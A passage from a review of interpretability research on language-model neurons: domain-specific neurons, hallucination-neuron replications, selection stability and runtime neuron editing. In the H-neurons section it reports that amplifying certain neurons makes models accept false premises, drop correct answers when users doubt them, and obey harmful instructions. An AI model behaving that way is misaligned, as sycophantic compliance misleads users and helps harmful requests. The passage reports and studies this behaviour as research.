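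Han and colleagues published that study in August 2026. They compared neurons across four domains, which they chose because each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain:

- **Language** (8 tasks): verb agreement, the plurals of invented words, and categories such as "sapphires, and other gems".
- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks): arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs.
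- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks): whether an object floats, bounces or melts, for example.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks): emotions, beliefs, goals and moral judgements.

Every task consisted of minimal pairs. In arithmetic, "86 + 15" might become "86 + 16". In a social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. The researchers scored each MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token before the answer and added up the scores for all the pairs in a task. They kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

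The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains. The neurons for all four were concentrated in the middle and later layers, where each domain had mostly different neurons. Language also had a substantial number in the early layers.

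For the ablations, the researchers chose neurons using one task and tested the model on another. They might choose neurons on determiner–noun agreement, then swap those neurons' activations between "The actresses" and "The actress" while the model completed a verb. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

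| Domain of the chosen neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

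This design is a stricter test than a comparison with random neurons, because the neurons from other domains are equal in number and have high scores for some task of their own. The effect was clearest for language neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy forty times as much on language tasks as on the others. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

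The averages give a lot of weight to formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 combinations in which the two tasks share a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Several of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same sums in digits and in words, which makes a high overlap less surprising.

### Does the type of ablation matter?

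Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation for their main results. Accuracy in other domains may have held up only because this method has no effect on a neuron whose activation is the same on the original and counterfactual prompts. For example, a neuron chosen for grammar might be essential to arithmetic but have the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with all three methods. Each cell shows the points of accuracy lost within the domain, followed by the loss in other domains.

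| Domain of the chosen neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Scores in the other domains fell little with any method, so the blind spot does not explain the result. But the losses within each domain were much smaller with mean and zero ablation than with swapped activations. Han and colleagues point out that swapped activations push the model towards the wrong answer. Mean and zero ablation remove useful information without adding false information, and with them physical reasoning scores fell by only 2 to 4 points. The model can evidently solve most of these problems without its top neurons for a related task, perhaps because other neurons hold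 the same information or later layers compensate, as in the studies of self-repair.

The separation between domains also depends on the number of neurons selected. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Counterfactual ablation of that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points outside it. The separation is therefore found in the highest-scoring neurons and fades quickly further down the ranking.

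### How separate the domains are

If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that they share about 460, so more than three-quarters of each task's top neurons are not on the other's list. An overlap of 3.0 per cent means that they share about 120. In a model with two million neurons, two random sets of 2,000 would share only about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, and tasks in the same domain still have mostly different ones. Han and colleagues call this organisation "modular", which fairly describes the contrast between the two overlaps but would be misleading if taken to mean that there is one fixed set of neurons for grammar and another for reasoning.

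Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning. Physical problems mention objects, and social ones mention people. Han and colleagues tested this explanation by clustering the tasks according to how similar their prompts were, using four measures of similarity. They scored each clustering by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

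| Basis for clustering | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

Sharing a domain also still predicted higher overlap after the researchers statistically controlled for each measure, although the effect was much weaker when they controlled for sentence embeddings than for any of the other three. These are good controls for the wording of the questions, but they don't cover the answers. Arithmetic problems all have a number as the answer, and agreement problems all require a choice between two forms of a word. Since the researchers scored neurons just before the answer, some of the shared neurons may help produce a certain type of answer, regardless of the reasoning that came before it. Comparing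 tasks that need the same reasoning but different types of answer would help distinguish these neurons from those involved in the reasoning.

Another control used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of the language problems but only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning problems. The reasoning scores were below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but hardly distinguished the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues infer that the separation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks and does not simply come from the data.

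That inference is plausible, but GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and has had no training in following instructions. A larger model might use separate neurons for different topics simply because it has more neurons. A more convincing test would compare models of the same size that differ in reasoning ability, or give a large model problems that use the same vocabulary but require no reasoning.

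The choice of problems further limits the conclusions. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model got both versions right, and included a task for a model only if that happened at least 60 per cent of the time. This makes sense for tracing how a model reaches a correct answer, since a wrong answer may involve no such process. But it doesn't show which neurons are involved when a model reasons badly, which is often what engineers want to fix. The researchers also kept only positive scores, which excludes neurons that push the model towards wrong answers.

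We also can't learn much about long reasoning from short problems, because each one ends in a single answer that the model gives immediately, whereas current models often write out many steps before they answer. Han and colleagues give one example of longer text, in which Qwen2.5-32B explains how heat affects a rubber band. With its language neurons zeroed, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, and with its physical-reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong. This is only one example, and it required zeroing the top 5 per cent of neurons, a range in which the ablations on short problems were much less selective.

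### A different answer from circuits

Hanna and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question and found less separation. They used five tasks that test the form of language, including verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five that test reasoning or knowledge, such as tracking which object is in which box. In five models with roughly two to eight billion parameters, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on each task. These circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers.

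Using the same measure of overlap as Han and colleagues, they found a median of 15 per cent between two language-form tasks, and 11 per cent both between two reasoning or knowledge tasks and between tasks of different kinds. They found no sign of a common circuit for grammar. Closely related tasks shared more. For example, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 43 per cent.

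The result was different when the researchers tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the circuit for task A intact, gave every other component its activations from the altered text, and measured faithfulness on task B. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between two language-form tasks and 0.14 between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks of different kinds, depending on the direction. This measure gives more weight to important components, whereas overlap counts every component equally. The researchers reasonably conclude that the two kinds of task differ in their mechanisms. Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 means a circuit for one grammar task typically recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

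The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included all of the model's MLP layers, so at that level of detail grammar and reasoning use the same MLP layers. Han and colleagues found different neurons within the same layers, a difference that an analysis of whole layers would miss. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller units, but used entries of each component's output rather than MLP neurons. Such entries had given Arora and colleagues circuits a hundred times too large. The overlaps between circuits were again low, but testing a circuit on another task separated grammar tasks from reasoning tasks more clearly than before. The remaining differences between the studies could come from the tasks, the size of the models or the use of only the top 0.1 per cent of neurons.

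These agreement and reasoning studies all use dense models, in which every token passes through every neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, the two texts of a minimal pair may pass through different MLPs, so a neuron can have an activation on one text and none on the other, leaving no natural value to swap in. Ablating a neuron in an early layer could also send the token to different experts later on, a sudden change that a gradient would not predict. Han and colleagues suggest that separate experts may help a model reason as well as save computation, and they cite work in which researchers trained experts to specialise along the lines of brain networks without losing reasoning performance. The developers of such a model choose the division of labour in advance, so finding it there would not show that it arises by itself.

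## Repeat studies and stability tests

Most of the neuron sets described so far come from one group of researchers using one selection method, and another group might find different neurons for the same skill. Several groups have re-examined one such claim, about neurons linked to hallucinations (answers that sound plausible but are false). The original researchers found these neurons with the same kind of classifier that singled out the sentiment neuron. Although avoiding hallucinations is not a language skill in the narrow sense, the same checks would work equally well on neurons for grammar or reasoning.

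### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six models for neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones. They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a dataset called TriviaQA and sampled ten answers to each question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times, leaving out those where it admitted that it did not know. At every token of a response, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer:

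contribution = length of (activation × output vector) / length of the whole MLP output

This measure involves no gradient, and it ignores the sign of the activation.

The researchers averaged these contributions over the tokens that state the answer, such as a name, and separately over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. An L1 penalty pushed most weights to zero, and they called the neurons left with positive weights "H-neurons". These made up 0.001 to 0.035 per cent of each model's neurons, or roughly nine in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B.

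For comparison, the researchers also trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell shows the percentage of responses classified correctly using the random neurons, then the percentage using the H-neurons. The classifiers learned only from general-knowledge questions. The last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Invented entities |
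|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 / 78.4 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 / 81.0 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

Across four datasets, the fourth being NQ-Open, the H-neurons predicted better than a random group of the same size in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on invented entities, where the H-neurons did worse than chance. This is good evidence that they predict better than an equally small random group, but it does not show how a larger random group would do.

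Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These rates rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points for each increase of 1 in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

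The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers report no experiment that scaled random neurons in the same way, and tripling the activations of any neurons might make a model less careful. The four benchmarks also do not measure how often the model gives false answers to ordinary trivia questions. It would not mean much if the models still answered such questions well without the neurons, because the researchers set the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, which favours neurons that the model can do without.

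### Why sparse regression discards near-copies

An L1 penalty can give a weight of zero to a neuron that is almost as informative as one it keeps. Suppose that neuron B's contribution is always 0.99 times neuron A's, and that the classifier predicts best when A has a weight of 2 and B has none. It would make exactly the same predictions with all the weight on B, at 2 / 0.99 = 2.02, or with the weight divided between them. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares:

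| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 4.08 |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 |

With the L1 penalty, the regression keeps A and discards B because of a 1 per cent difference. If noise in another sample made B's contributions slightly larger than A's, the regression would keep B and discard A. The L2 penalty keeps both neurons, with almost equal weights. A short list of neurons from an L1 regression therefore shows that a few neurons are enough for the prediction, but not that the others lack the information.

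### Checking the selection

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, proposed five checks for claims of this kind and applied them to hallucination neurons. They tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Like the original researchers, they kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers. But they counted refusals as wrong, so some of their "hallucinations" may have been refusals.

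Their probes also detected hallucinations. They report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma, it was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. They say their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the two studies calculate the gap differently. Their TriviaQA gap of 0.311 is the AUROC minus 0.5, whereas the original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of the H-neurons minus that of random neurons. They also attribute the original gaps to a different family of models, although the figures match the original results for Gemma 3 4B.

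A fairer comparison uses accuracy for both studies, with probes trained on TriviaQA and equal weight for hallucinations and correct answers. The original probe scores 76.9 per cent on TriviaQA, 70.7 on NQ-Open and 71.0 on BioASQ, and the new one scores 71.2, 65.3 and 78.1. The new study therefore replicates the detection result but doesn't improve on it overall.

The first three checks concern which neurons the regression selects. These are the results for Gemma:

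| Dataset | Neurons selected | Highly correlated with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

To check for near-copies, Cavus and colleagues searched the unselected neurons for the one most correlated with each selected neuron, and counted a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value as high. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a partner this close. The regression therefore probably selected from among similar neurons, but two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so they may not be interchangeable. The researchers do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner this close. A more direct test would replace each selected neuron with its partner and measure how much accuracy the probe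 loses.

The resampling check repeats the selection on five new training sets, each drawn at random from the original set so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Overlap is the measure that Han and colleagues used for their 46 tasks. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share about six. This overlap is far more than chance would produce among Gemma's 348,160 neurons, but below the 0.7 that the researchers suggest for a stable result. They describe all their thresholds as rules of thumb.

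Whether an overlap of 0.47 counts as stable depends on the claim being tested. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained their own classifiers with five random seeds and found almost the same average overlap, 0.467. They took this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The result supports that claim, but it is also evidence against a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

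*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found much steadier selections in a different task, recognising text that a language model wrote. Overlaps between training runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with about 0.004 by chance, although the units were entries of BERT's running state. Even a perfectly stable selection might not be the only good one. If B's contribution were 0.99 times A's in every sample, the regression would select A every time, even though B would be almost as good.

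The third check compares the selection with the highest-ranked neurons under an L2 penalty. Only three of the 22 selected neurons were near the top of both rankings, and one would expect such low agreement from groups of similar neurons. For example, if 20 near-copies share a total weight of 2, each gets about 0.1 under the L2 penalty, so a neuron with no copies and a weight of 0.5 ranks above them all. Under the L1 penalty, one of the copies would instead keep a weight of 2 and rank at the top.

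### A close look at the causal test

For the fourth check, a random baseline, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the proportion of 500 questions the models answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
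|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from the selected neurons. The researchers report statistically significant effects beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the zeroed model with the unchanged one. It does not test whether zeroing the selected neurons has a different effect from zeroing random ones, and readers cannot judge this from the table because it gives no range for the random neurons.

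The direction of the effect is also odd. If these neurons caused hallucinations, one would expect the model to give more correct answers without them, but it gave fewer. This could still fit the idea that the neurons encode compliance, because a less compliant model might refuse more often, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Another possible reason is that the researchers kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which may have included some with negative weights that contributed more to correct answers. A third possibility, which the researchers mention, is general damage to the model. This would also explain why doubling the activations lowered accuracy. Counting refusals separately and zeroing only the neurons with positive weights would help distinguish these explanations.

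*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) has a better design for this kind of test. The plan was to suppress and amplify neurons associated with invented references, and to repeat the suppression on five random sets of neurons of the same size. Using several random sets shows how much the effect varies between them. The output remained in a valid format in at least 97 per cent of cases in every condition.

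### Other datasets and other models

The fifth check is whether different datasets lead to the same neurons. In Gemma, the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's set for TriviaQA also shared three neurons with MedGemma's set for BioASQ. One neuron in layer 16 was shared in both comparisons between TriviaQA and BioASQ, and Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it on its own.

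They calculate that even the single shared neuron is statistically significant, since sets of ten and eight neurons drawn at random from the whole model would share 0.0002 neurons on average. But random selection is a weak comparison because some neurons may turn up in many selections whatever the task, as the overlaps between Han and colleagues' domains suggest. Comparing the sets with neurons selected for an unrelated property of the same answers would be more informative.

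Probes can transfer between datasets even when the selected neurons differ. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected for the two datasets did not overlap. The BioASQ probe reached 0.646 on NQ-Open, and its accuracy with the original cut-off was exactly at chance.

Transfer was worse in a study with more varied tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi tested five models with three to eight billion parameters on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. They conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. However, they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including misjudged financial sentiment and overlooked weaknesses in code, and such different mistakes may have little in common to detect. Transfer was best between law and science, at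 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two share a form of logical reasoning, but both datasets also consist of multiple-choice questions.

In their experiments, zeroing the neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points within the same domain, and tripling the neurons' activations changed it by less than 0.1. Neither change was statistically significant.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on medical questions. To address the question the original baseline left open, it compared selected neurons with random groups of increasing size from the same layer. Selection helped mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons, and by about 300 the advantage was gone. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.859, within 0.007 of the best probe in every model. The top 50 neurons also depended on the token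 at which the researchers measured them, and the sets from two positions overlapped by at most 0.032.

Random neurons may succeed because they carry information about which dataset a question came from. The scores appear to pool four datasets with very different hallucination rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, gave false answers to 74 per cent of the questions in one dataset and 5 per cent in another. Based on the published counts, a classifier that only identified the dataset and predicted its average rate would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.80 for the best probe. For PMC-LLaMA, the figures are 0.76 and 0.77. Almost any few hundred neurons could probably be used to identify the dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, identifying the dataset would give only about 0.67, while the probe reached 0.86, so that probe must also have detected something about the answers.

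Vankadaru and colleagues then steered the models by changing the selected neurons. The output moved by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. The selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect than random ones, but this result doesn't establish that. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant effect on correctness, though some of the test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinations, which could have been too few to detect one.

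Three repeat studies found that editing the selected neurons had little or no effect on the truth of answers beyond that of editing random neurons. They did not repeat the original experiments on compliance, so it is still unknown whether editing random neurons would have produced the same changes in those experiments.

### Stable neurons that are not specific

Gradient-based selections can be much more stable than these. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, first examined earlier methods for finding the "knowledge neurons" of single facts. They had GPT-4o reword each of 1,000 facts and searched GPT-J for the neurons behind each version. Different wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3 per cent of their neurons, or 27.5 per cent according to the paper's introduction. Zeroing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4 per cent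 of facts, and zeroing random neurons lowered it for 82.6 per cent.

The researchers then looked for neurons that matter across a whole dataset, which they call commonality neurons. They calculated integrated gradients for every token of the correct answers, averaged each neuron's scores over all the examples, and kept the neurons with unusually high or low averages. In Llama 2 7B, they selected nearly 500 neurons, about 0.14 per cent of the total, for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they split the problems in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets shared 96.4 per cent of their neurons.

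Averages over 800 problems vary less than scores from a single prompt. The result shows that the method measures something consistently, but a neuron that strongly affects every kind of text would also appear in both halves. The neurons for Emotion, a dataset for recognising emotions in text, shared 43 per cent with those for film reviews and 40 per cent with those for mathematics. One would expect a larger gap, since Emotion and the film reviews both test sentiment.

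The researchers also zeroed each set of neurons and tested the model on other datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy for Llama 2 7B, in percentage points.

| Neurons zeroed | Mathematics | Emotion | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Emotion | 0 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Code | 0 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

The model had solved none of the mathematics problems to begin with, so its accuracy on them could not fall. On Emotion, zeroing the task's own neurons cut accuracy from 17.6 to 3.4 per cent, and zeroing the mathematics neurons cut it slightly more. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The commonality neurons therefore affect accuracy far more than random ones, but they fail a test of specificity. An accuracy of 3.4 per cent is low even for guessing among a handful of emotions, so the model may have stopped giving valid answers.

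Training experiments gave similar results. When Huang and colleagues trained only the mathematics neurons for one pass through the data, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0 to 24.5 per cent, while training the same number of random neurons left it at 0. But accuracy rose to 25.4 per cent when they disabled the mathematics neurons and trained all the others, so the model could learn the task without them. Training the Emotion neurons on emotions raised accuracy on mathematics by 24 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from learning how to present answers. The researchers describe the neurons as a collection of capabilities. The overlap between datasets suggests they serve several purposes, but the evidence that any of them are specifically for mathematics is weak.

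### Separating the ranking from the probe

A probe's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to whether researchers have chosen the right neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested two classifiers on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, giving each classifier the rankings from their three methods as well as reversed and random rankings. In about half of the combinations, one classifier eventually did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. One of the classifiers was better at memorising individual words, a weakness that control tasks can expose, and its high accuracy was little evidence of the quality of its ranking.

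In every combination, though, the three rankings shared more of their top 100 units, out of 768, than the 1.7 expected by chance. In the ranking by average values, the top 100 units for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 units in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

To test specificity, Antverg and Belinkov counted how often an edit changed only the intended attribute of a word. An edit for tense should turn "makes" into "made", but not into "prepared". In one layer, they shifted 50 units towards the average values for the other grammatical gender in Spanish, multiplying the shift by up to eight. This made 49 per cent of the model's predictions wrong, and in 37 per cent of all predictions the only change was the intended one. Zeroing the same number of units made just 1 per cent of predictions wrong, none of them in the intended way. Someone who tried only zeroing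 might have concluded that the units were irrelevant to gender.

The table matches each claim about a set of neurons with a test and a result that would refute it.

| Claim about the neurons | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| They predict the answer | Train a probe on some examples and test it on new ones, alongside random neurons and a classifier that uses only the model's logits | The probe does no better than these comparisons |
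| They help cause the answer | Change their activations, and make the same change to many random sets from the same layers | The effect is within the range of the random sets, in an experiment large enough to detect a difference |
| They are specific to the skill | Measure other skills after the same change, and compare with neurons chosen for those skills | Other skills suffer as much, or the other neurons do as much damage to this skill |
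| They are the only neurons that carry the skill | Resample the data, swap in correlated neurons, and search again with the original set excluded | A different set works equally well |
| They generalise | Keep the same neurons and test them on new datasets, wordings and versions of the model | They do no better than random neurons |

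## Trials of adjusting neurons while a model runs

Researchers edit neurons to learn what the neurons do, and also to improve a model or change its style. A runtime edit changes some activations as the model computes them but leaves the stored weights alone, so switching the edit off restores the original model.

### Scaling, fixing and offsets

Nearly all runtime edits take one of three forms. If *a* is the activation that a neuron would normally have on a token, then

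scaling: new activation = α × a

fixing: new activation = c

offset: new activation = a + δ

Scaling a neuron's activation by 0 switches the neuron off, scaling by 1 changes nothing, and scaling by a negative number reverses its contribution. The experiments on hallucination neurons used scaling, while those on the sentiment neuron fixed its value at 1 or −1.

In the "The parents" example, each unit of the neuron's activation added 0.4 to the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". The table shows how much each edit would change that difference.

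| Normal activation | Scaled by 2 | Fixed at 2 | Offset of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| −1 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 |

Scaling acts only on tokens where the neuron is active. An offset acts equally on every token, even where the neuron would have been inactive. Fixing the activation also affects every token, and it erases any information the activation carried.

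Because an offset is constant, it adds the same multiple of the neuron's output vector to the running state each time. Offsets to fifty neurons in one layer therefore add up to a single fixed vector. This makes offset editing a special case of a common technique, adding a "steering vector" to the running state. In offset editing, the steering vector is built from the output vectors of a few neurons.

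This makes offsets a poor fit for some skills. Suppose that a neuron in the last layer has an activation of 1 on favourable reviews and −1 on unfavourable ones, and that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad". Doubling the activation raises this difference by 0.5 on favourable reviews and lowers it by 0.5 on unfavourable ones. An offset of 1 raises it by 0.5 on both, which makes the model more positive but no better at telling the reviews apart. Offsets suit tendencies that should be the same for every input, such as a tone or a language. They could still improve a skill indirectly, for example by making the model more likely to check each step.

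Researchers have to choose the strength of any edit and how many neurons to change. Zhao and colleagues found that the effects became harder to predict as they shifted more neurons by larger amounts, so theory is little help in choosing the best settings. Researchers usually try several settings and keep the best, which is sound if they choose them using different problems from those in the final test.

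### From Dallas to Austin

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for these steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this type. They scored the neurons with RelP, taking the sum of the model's five highest logits as the output. For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum.

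They picked 23 neurons from these by hand, guided by short descriptions that a language model had written in earlier work. They sorted the neurons into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). The labels are approximate. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

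The researchers then scaled each group by a single factor, chosen from between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. The model may be able to get from Dallas to Texas without a general notion of a state, or other neurons may carry the same information. In either case, a high attribution score and a fitting description did not guarantee that scaling a group would change the answer.

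A factor of −4 reverses a neuron's contribution and makes it four times as large, which may be far outside the normal range. The experiment, which covers only one question, therefore shows that these groups can change the answer, but not that they normally determine it.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it used a single neuron, milder factors and all 50 questions. The neuron, in layer 23, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group and is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model had already computed the state and that the neuron contributes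 to the final step.

### AdaRAS and competition mathematics

The capital experiments turned right answers into wrong ones, which is easier than the reverse because there are many ways to disrupt a computation. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers. Their method, AdaRAS, adds offsets to neurons while a model works through mathematics and coding problems. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

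To choose the neurons, they had the model attempt each of about 15 problems many times, and matched correct attempts with wrong attempts at the same problem. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens of an attempt and calculated

S = average activation in correct attempts − average activation in wrong attempts

The researchers kept only neurons whose average was positive in either correct or wrong attempts and negative in the other. From these, they selected the 50 with the largest differences between the two averages, about 0.03 per cent of the model's neurons. At every token the model wrote, they added an offset of α × S to each selected neuron, where S is its average in correct attempts minus its average in wrong ones. For example, if a neuron averages 0.3 in correct attempts and −0.2 in wrong ones, S is 0.5. With α at 0.3, the offset is 0.15, which is 30 per cent of the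 distance from the wrong average to the correct one.

In early tests, the offsets also turned some correct answers into incorrect ones. The researchers therefore added a gate, a small classifier that uses the model's activations on the problem text to predict whether the model will fail. AdaRAS applies the offsets only when the gate predicts failure. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the gate had an AUROC of 0.83. The gate has to be trained, and for AIME this took 828 labelled samples, although Dong and colleagues describe AdaRAS as needing no additional training.

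Their largest gains were on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy rose from 47.83 to 60.87 per cent on the first set and from 40.91 to 54.55 per cent on the second. But the researchers had set aside 15 of the 60 problems for choosing neurons, which left only 23 and 22 for testing. Converting all the percentages back into numbers of problems gives a more modest picture:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved without the edit | Solved with AdaRAS | Gain in percentage points |
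|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-24 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 13.0 |
| AIME-25 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 13.6 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 | 5.3 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 | 4.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 115 | 118 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 149 | 104 | 109 | 3.4 |
| MBPP | 378 | 260 | 273 | 3.4 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 220 | 229 | 2.4 |

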